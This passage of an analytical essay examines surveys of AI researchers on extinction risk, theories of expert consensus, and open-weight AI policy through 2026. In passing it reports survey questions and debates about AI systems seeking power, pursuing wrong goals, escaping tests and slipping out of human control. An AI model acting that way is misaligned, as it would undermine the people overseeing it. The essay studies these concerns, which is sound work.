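Because the median and the mean differ, each side can also choose which to emphasize. Suppose ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74 per cent. These invented answers have the same median (5 per cent) and mean (16.2 per cent) as the real ones, and the three highest make up more than four-fifths of the total. The median is a better guide to the typical researcher. The mean takes account of how worried the most worried researchers are, but a fairly small group can change it a lot.

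The researchers' answers also do not fit the two camps that argued on X. Among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Among those who expected bad outcomes, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

Opinion was just as mixed on the reasons for worry. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. They also rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only taking actions to gain power had a median rating below an even chance.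 This gives LeCun some support, though the question was about whether systems would take such actions, not whether they would succeed.

### The edition published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean rose to 18.3 per cent.

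The median doubled in just over a year, but opinion shifted much less. Across the three direct questions, 51 per cent of respondents in 2024 gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent in 2023 when the answers are combined in the same way. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5 until slightly more than half of them say 10 or more, and then jumps. The increase is probably too large to be chance if the two groups of respondents are comparable, but it amounts to roughly one researcher in 22 moving from below 10 per cent to 10 per cent or more.

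Twenty-six per cent of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or higher. Respondents overall were almost evenly divided when asked what global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed. The share who wanted progress to be much slower had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

The results were 21 months old when they came out, and respondents had not seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026. The AI Impacts team also thought the survey probably under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the conferences it draws on. The effect on the results is hard to guess, because those companies employ both people who left academia to work on safety and people who are confident that what they are building is safe.

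### Priorities among risks, and the missing question about openness

AI Impacts asked researchers about specific dangers over the next thirty years, and they worried most about those already familiar in 2023. Portfolio reported that in the 2024 answers, 83 per cent thought AI's potential to make false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70 per cent were concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The figures were 46 and 43 per cent on two questions about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

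Another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, found an even larger difference. Only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Judging by its size, this was probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4 per cent according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods. The result supports the civil society groups' complaint that the summit had its priorities wrong, but it does not contradict the extinction estimates, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name deepfakes as their main concern.

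*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. In late 2025, 272 experts from different countries rated 24 risks. They thought that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. The threshold for "catastrophic" was far below extinction, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

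Even with practical safety measures in place, the experts still put five risks above 10 per cent. Two were dangerous capabilities and "weapons & cyberattacks", the kind of danger that made officials cautious about open release. A third was the centralisation of power, which the joint statement's signatories hoped openness would prevent. The other two were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts therefore took both sides' fears seriously, but these results do not show whether they thought releasing weights would reduce the total danger.

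The published AI Impacts results do not answer that question either, so the best-known survey of academics in the field does not test LeCun's claim that most of them supported open research. He may well have been right. A proper test would need separate questions about publishing papers, releasing small models and releasing the weights of the most capable models, because support for publishing papers is not evidence of support for releasing those weights.

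The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of the respondents, 52.4 per cent agreed with LeCun that AI would need a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work. With so few respondents, either figure could be wrong by nine or ten percentage points through chance alone.

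### Who answered, and who did not

In 2023, 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded to its survey. Of the respondents asked the first question, 47 per cent gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. The share among everyone contacted could range from about 7 per cent, if all the researchers who did not reply would have given a lower number, to about 92 per cent, if all of them would have given at least 10 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone does not rule them out, so the survey's value depends on whether the respondents' views differed from those of the researchers who did not reply.

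A public event at Harvard shows how unusual a self-selected group can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience was asked nearly the same question before the event began and gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than people who don't, though the audience also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later.

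Grace's team tried to avoid this problem by offering respondents $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts calculated that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5 per cent.

Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the field look more worried.

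The best reply to the charge of bias is that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about AI risk also gave a median of 5 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so committed campaigners cannot have produced that figure. They could still have raised the mean, or the share giving at least 10 per cent, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. The median can miss this difference because people answer in round numbers.

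AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Grace thought it was reasonable to ask about funding, but replied that money for this work was easy to find and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. The team published the anonymised answers, so sceptics can examine them for themselves.

### Unstable answers from people who are not forecasters

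The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. In 2023, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that it would be feasible by 2047 for machines to do every *task* better than people, but for every *occupation* the year was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, which was still 56 years in the 2024 edition.

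The median answer was 10 per cent for extinction through loss of control and 5 per cent for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is included in the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference between 51 and 47 per cent in the table is small enough to be due to chance. Naming a mechanism may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

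In a more troubling study, which Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues found that college-educated members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events. Someone who writes "5 per cent" may therefore mean only "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace and colleagues hoped that researchers' quantitative training would protect them from such a large effect, but did not test this by showing some respondents the same examples.

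Karger's team also asked several kinds of expert to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to an unprecedented event, but publishing at a machine-learning conference is no evidence of forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues conceded that their respondents, though experts in AI research, might lack general forecasting skill.

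Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Sceptics might worry more if they knew more about AI safety. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to study its dangers, so a link between knowledge and worry would not show which came first.

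This weakens the reply about respondents who had barely considered the subject. Their answers are good evidence that campaigners did not take over the survey, but they are not much use for judging the risk of extinction, because there is little reason to defer to a specialist in image recognition on a question she has discussed only a couple of times, and casually.

Grace defended the survey by saying it disproved the common assumption that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. She also argued that governments are guessing about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She did not think anyone should treat the survey's numbers as reliable forecasts.

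### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Even if a survey found that nearly all researchers agreed, they could all be wrong for the same reason. The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argued in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that an outsider who cannot judge a claim directly may infer that it is true from experts' agreement only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement, better than luck, a common bias or a decision to present a united front.

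One of his examples is a 1956 American report on atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about safe doses but hid this from the public. They feared that physicists would claim authority over the subject if the geneticists appeared divided, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

Miller set three conditions, which an agreement can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

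- **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by the claim and accept the same kinds of evidence for it.
- **Varied evidence.** Several different lines of evidence appear to support the claim.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree are socially diverse, which makes a common interest or prejudice a less likely explanation.

Miller did not think consensus required unanimity. He thought there was a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists deny it. By this standard, LeCun's and Ng's dissent would not have ruled out a consensus if nearly everyone else had agreed.

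Surveys do badly on the first condition. Miller discussed the philosopher Steve Fuller's argument that agreement in a poll is "accidental", because each person has formed a view alone and the pollsters have not checked that everyone understands the question in the same way. Miller accepted that an accidental consensus cannot show knowledge. AI Impacts did ask test respondents to think aloud as they answered, which probably removed some misunderstandings, but the gap between tasks and occupations suggests that others remained. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Miller, 2024) returns to the question of how to recognise a consensus that amounts to knowledge, and to the treatment of scientific dissent.

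The test gives different results for the three propositions about harm, extinction and uncertainty that readers could take from the summit's documents.

The claim that AI can do serious harm easily meets the test for expert consensus. The evidence includes audits of biased systems, laboratory tests of hacking and real cases of people victimized by faked sexual images. Researchers as different as Birhane and Bengio accept the claim, and LeCun and Ng also took misuse seriously. At Bletchley, the governments added "even catastrophic" without defining "catastrophic", so it is less clear whether the stronger claim meets the test. Miller gives a similar example, the final document of a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one scholar, delegates could agree on it partly because they could interpret terms such as "family planning" differently. The Delphi experts at least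 had examples of what counted as a catastrophe.

Miller's conditions apply only where experts agree, and researchers do not agree that AI threatens humanity with extinction. In the 2024 answers, they split almost exactly in half over whether the chance was at least 10 per cent. They also lack a shared standard of evidence, since each side can reconcile the same escape from a test with its own view, and there are few lines of evidence. The claim may still be true, but an outsider cannot infer it from what experts say.

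The claim that experts agree the question is open falls between the other two. Grace and colleagues found that respondents agreed most widely on a few points, one of which was that many different futures were possible. In 2023, 64 per cent gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. LeCun, who according to Field put the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, would presumably have been among the more than one-third who did not. A person who answers 1 per cent and one who answers 60 per cent also both count as uncertain, although they would hardly describe the question in the same way.

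Experts come closer to the kind of consensus Miller had in mind when they discuss a text and accept it together. The roundtable on loss of control and Bengio's international reports fit that description better than any poll, and both left the question of extinction open. Miller's radiation example is a reason for caution, because a committee can also agree on wording that hides how much its members disagree.

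## What the dissent changed in public opinion and policy

The joint statement and the argument on X may have affected public opinion and policy even though neither was good evidence of what most researchers believed. People who heard that famous scientists disagreed might have become less willing to support rules for AI, and ministers might have become more reluctant to restrict open models. Researchers can test the effect on the public by experiment, but they have to judge the effect on ministers from what the ministers decided, when they decided it, and what other reasons they had.

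### Experiments on scientific dissent

The closest experimental evidence comes from research on environmental policy. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) used a survey experiment to compare support at different levels of scientific certainty. Even modest dissent among scientists lowered support, and the effect did not depend on respondents' socioeconomic background.

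*Support for climate policy and societal action* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011) had already linked Americans' support for climate policy to how far they thought scientists agreed. A survey like this cannot show which came first, because people who dislike carbon taxes may prefer to believe that scientists are divided. The experiment is stronger evidence that dissent itself changes minds. Ding and colleagues also noted that organised opponents of climate laws had tried to convince the public that scientists disagreed widely, which suggests that those opponents expected it to work.

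If this result carried over directly, LeCun and Ng would have reduced public support for Sunak somewhat. But nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so news of dissent in that field is misleading. Surveys found that AI researchers are divided over extinction risk, so news of their disagreement is accurate. A little dissent may also matter less when people never thought the experts agreed.

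Climate sceptics usually oppose climate policy as well as the science, whereas Birhane dismissed extinction risk but still wanted AI companies held responsible for the harm they cause. A voter who heard both sides of the AI dispute might therefore want different rules, but not fewer. The joint statement did not dispute the danger of extinction, so its readers learned mainly that experts disagreed about whether AI models should be kept closed.

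A direct test of the dissent's effect on public opinion would randomly assign people to read a warning from Hinton, the same warning with LeCun's reply, or neither. Researchers would then ask all three groups about compulsory testing and, separately, about restrictions on releasing model weights. The Munk debate of June 2023 was a crude version of this test. The audience voted before and after the debate, and shifted only a few percentage points towards the sceptics. Because the audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, the result only weakly suggests that a public dispute between experts changes few minds.

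### Experiments on extinction warnings

There is better evidence on the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. They read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or promoted its benefits.

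The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but their concern about present harms remained high. The University of Zurich quoted Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about other AI harms, such as deepfakes. They are much weaker evidence against the civil society letter of October 2023, whose signatories were complaining about a government's agenda. A two-day summit has limited sessions and seats, and British officials had deliberately left bias and mass automation to other meetings. The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, while the campaigners objected to months of coverage and political attention.

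Extinction warnings may also do little to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced sustained public action. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the warnings to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they favoured talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of the authors work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they were more interested in what persuades people than in which danger is greatest.

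LeCun and Ng feared that extinction warnings would lead to bad laws. These studies make it less likely that public pressure would produce such laws. The warnings could still have influenced a few politicians directly, as they did Sunak.

### Dowden, Biden's executive order and the Commerce Department

Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, defended open source AI at the summit within days of the joint statement, so the statement could have influenced him. But the government's discussion paper had described open release as essential for innovation and wider safety research before Mozilla published anything, so Dowden was defending a position his own officials already held. He also had an economic reason to hold it, because British start-ups build products on free models.

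The American consultation on open models cannot have been a response to the statement, because President Biden ordered it on 30 October 2023, a day before the earliest date that reports give for the statement. Writing for Mozilla, Surman and his co-author welcomed the order's request that the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, protect small businesses. They also wrote that the order contained many ideas that foundations, think tanks, researchers and activists had promoted for years. Some signatories may therefore have influenced the order through earlier work.

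The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, collected comments in early 2024 and reported that July. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that point or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government gather evidence on risks and benefits, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

This was close to what Surman had asked for. The agency's reasoning drew partly on the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues had developed in a paper with nine of the joint statement's signatories among its authors. Officials could apply the paper's method, whereas the statement had only given them a list of people who favoured openness. The agency did not adopt the statement's conclusion that openness is essential to safety.

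Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but American policy did not turn against open models. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them, partly because it wanted the rest of the world to build on American technology. The United States had a rival in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a strong open-weight model that January.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempted open source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they were capable enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. As in Washington, lobbying for openness had begun before the joint statement. Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others asked lawmakers for better treatment of open source in July 2023, three months before people from the same organisations signed the statement.

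### From the Columbia Convenings to Paris

The signatories' own meetings have the clearest connection to the statement. Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics held a first convening on definitions of openness and a second on openness and safety. The second was in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, the day before a meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. *A different take on AI safety* (Bdeir, François and Peran, 2024) presented the research agenda from the second convening. Ayah Bdeir and Camille François had both signed the joint statement.

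A research agenda was useful because the statement had asserted that openness could make AI safer without explaining what anyone should study or build. The convening was also an official event in the preparations for the next summit, which France was to host in Paris, so people who had criticised Bletchley from outside were now contributing to those preparations.

Anne Bouverot, who had signed the statement, was President Macron's special envoy for the Paris summit of February 2025. Jean-Noël Barrot, who had signed in 2023 as digital minister, was by then France's foreign minister. The hosts dropped "safety" from the name, calling the meeting the AI Action Summit, and gave more attention to jobs, AI in the public interest and the environment. The final declaration listed openness alongside safety among its aims. Mitchell Baker's complaint that month about how Bletchley had treated open source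 fits this change of emphasis.

France had its own reasons to favour open models, most obviously Mistral, so its position at the summits need not reflect the influence of the joint statement's supporters. In September 2023 the French government had appointed Bouverot to co-chair its AI commission, with LeCun, Arthur Mensch and Cédric O among the members. All four signed the statement several weeks later. Their signatures look more like a product of an existing French policy network than the origin of French policy.

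The change in Paris extended beyond France. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In remarks Anthropic later quoted, he also warned that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. Rivalry with China soon mattered more in the politics of open models than the argument about extinction.

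### The open-weights letter of July 2026

By July 2026 American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training on that model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied the accusation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

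On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text and the original signatories. At least six of the 25 had staff who had signed the 2023 joint statement: Mozilla, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

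The two texts make overlapping arguments about safety, but the later one is more specific.

| | Joint statement, 2023 | Open-weights letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Individuals | Companies and other organisations |
| Risks acknowledged | Malicious users and ill-equipped developers | Developers lose control of released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse |
| How openness makes AI safer | Public access and scrutiny | Outside scrutiny, stronger defences against hackers, and less dependence on a few closed models |
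| Strength of the claim | Open approaches "will be critical" | Openness "may be one of the most important paths" |
| Main requests | Investment in approaches from open source to open science | More computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and tools, no premature restrictions |

The 2023 signatories had left out the problem that nobody can take back a released model. The companies addressed it by arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argued that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

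This is a better argument than a general appeal to history. In Hugging Face's investigation that month, described earlier, for example, defenders needed an open model. But the companies had to show that open release would help defenders more than attackers, and they offered no measurement of this. Like the 2023 signatories, they argued only against "relying solely on closed models". They also wanted safeguards tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would put the burden of proof on people who wanted to restrict a release.

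Neither text mentions extinction or loss of control. The companies' signatures are also weaker evidence of scientific opinion than LeCun's or Pineau's, because a company can sign a letter that many of its own researchers would reject.

Most of the companies had something to gain. Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of AI through open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, added that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to depend less on Nvidia, so developers and users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Michele Catasta of Replit, which sells software built on other companies' models, told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Forlini thought that some of the concern was probably genuine but that everyone involved had a business interest in preventing a ban.

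That interest explains the letter better than the joint statement does. The 2023 signatories had provided a safety argument, which several of their organisations reused, but Dell and Palantir joined the campaign because of the threat of a ban.

### Whether OpenAI signed

Press reports conflict on who signed the letter because the list kept growing. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. That was true when the letter first appeared, and Nvidia's copy includes none of them. Arkolith's *Open-Weight AI Letter Turns Policy Into a Cost Fight* recorded that Microsoft's copy had 35 signatories by 25 July, including OpenAI. TechRadar also reported that OpenAI had signed, but Google was still missing at that point.

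OpenAI signed a day late. Google also signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Both names appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic never signed.

OpenAI signed soon after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies, on 22 July, as sharing a wary position on open models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters the next day that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suggested that the company might be worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

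The letter did not commit OpenAI to releasing anything. Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). As with Schneier and Tang in 2023, support for open models coexisted with concern about where AI was heading.

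In 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would shut out open research. Less than three years later, the companies of two of them had signed a letter defending open weights. The letter makes it harder to believe that closed developers had a lasting alliance against open models, but it doesn't show that LeCun's charge was wrong in 2023, when Altman was proposing licences.

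### Amodei's reply

Critics now directed the charge of regulatory capture mainly at Anthropic. Some, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety arguments to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and acknowledged that banning Chinese ones would shield American companies, including his own, from competition.

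He gave two reasons why he thought such a ban would not work. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do without releasing them. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

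He proposed three other measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones.

Amodei agreed with the companies that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control, but he rejected their claims about safety. He thought it at least as likely that open models would make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. For example, he said a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case.

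The example shows why evidence from hacking cannot settle the question for every danger. A company can install a software fix overnight, but vaccinating a country takes much longer. Amodei did not demonstrate that any open model could give such help, and he wanted tests to find out whether one could.

His distinction between testing and banning is real, but the same test could block an open model and permit a closed one with the same dangerous capability. The closed model might pass because its developer can add filters and monitor customers, while the open model might fail because users can remove the filters. Amodei would presumably regard this as the test working properly, and LeCun could regard it as the outcome he had warned about. The effect on competition would depend largely on where the government set the threshold and who ran the tests.

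### What governments decided afterwards

In early August, the Trump administration completed a framework under which companies would voluntarily submit certain models for government testing before release. People familiar with the matter said American open-weight models were exempt (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities.

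The July letter may have helped secure the exemption, but Forlini had reported on 28 July that the framework was nearly finished. The administration had also been promoting American open models for a year. There is no sign that the 2023 joint statement contributed.

The exemption is hard to justify on grounds of safety alone, because officials can have a closed model withdrawn after release, as they did with Anthropic's in June, but they cannot do the same with an open one. The exemption would matter less as long as American open models remained well behind the best closed ones. Closed models received the heaviest official scrutiny, the reverse of what LeCun and Ng had feared in 2023.

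The restrictions that governments did adopt were mostly about China. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It made the order public on 19 October, months after the restrictions took effect. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* dates the order to 24 July, and CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates it to 26 June. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

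Officials worried about security flaws and about DeepSeek sending users' data to servers in China. The worry about data applies mainly to DeepSeek's own hosted service, because an agency that ran the downloaded weights on its own computers could keep its data there. The order still covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Its stated reasons have little to do with whether open release makes AI dangerous in general.

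In November the administration also came closer to one of Amodei's proposals by restricting remote access to advanced American chips, to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power abroad. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

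Officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI developers by November, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. They were discussing a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three people familiar with the plan described it, but it was unclear whether it had much support inside the administration.

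Members of Congress wanted the government to help build an American alternative to Chinese open models. A House report that month examined why American companies relied on the Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) singled out the report's recommendation that the United States develop its own open-weight ecosystem. In August, 60 per cent of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Uren found the report's account of the security risks vague and thought dependence on cheaper Chinese models was the bigger danger.

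The joint statement had also called for investment in openness, but its signatories wanted independent research, public accountability and new competitors. The House report focused mainly on dependence on China. A government worried about that dependence could subsidise American open-weight models without asking their developers to publish training data or allow independent audits.

China was also reconsidering its position. In October Beijing proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large language models, to its export control list, according to The Insider's *США запретили федеральным ведомствам пользоваться китайским ИИ DeepSeek из-за угрозы нацбезопасности*. If the controls covered open weights, American companies could lose access to future Chinese models whatever Washington decided, though copies they had already downloaded would keep working.
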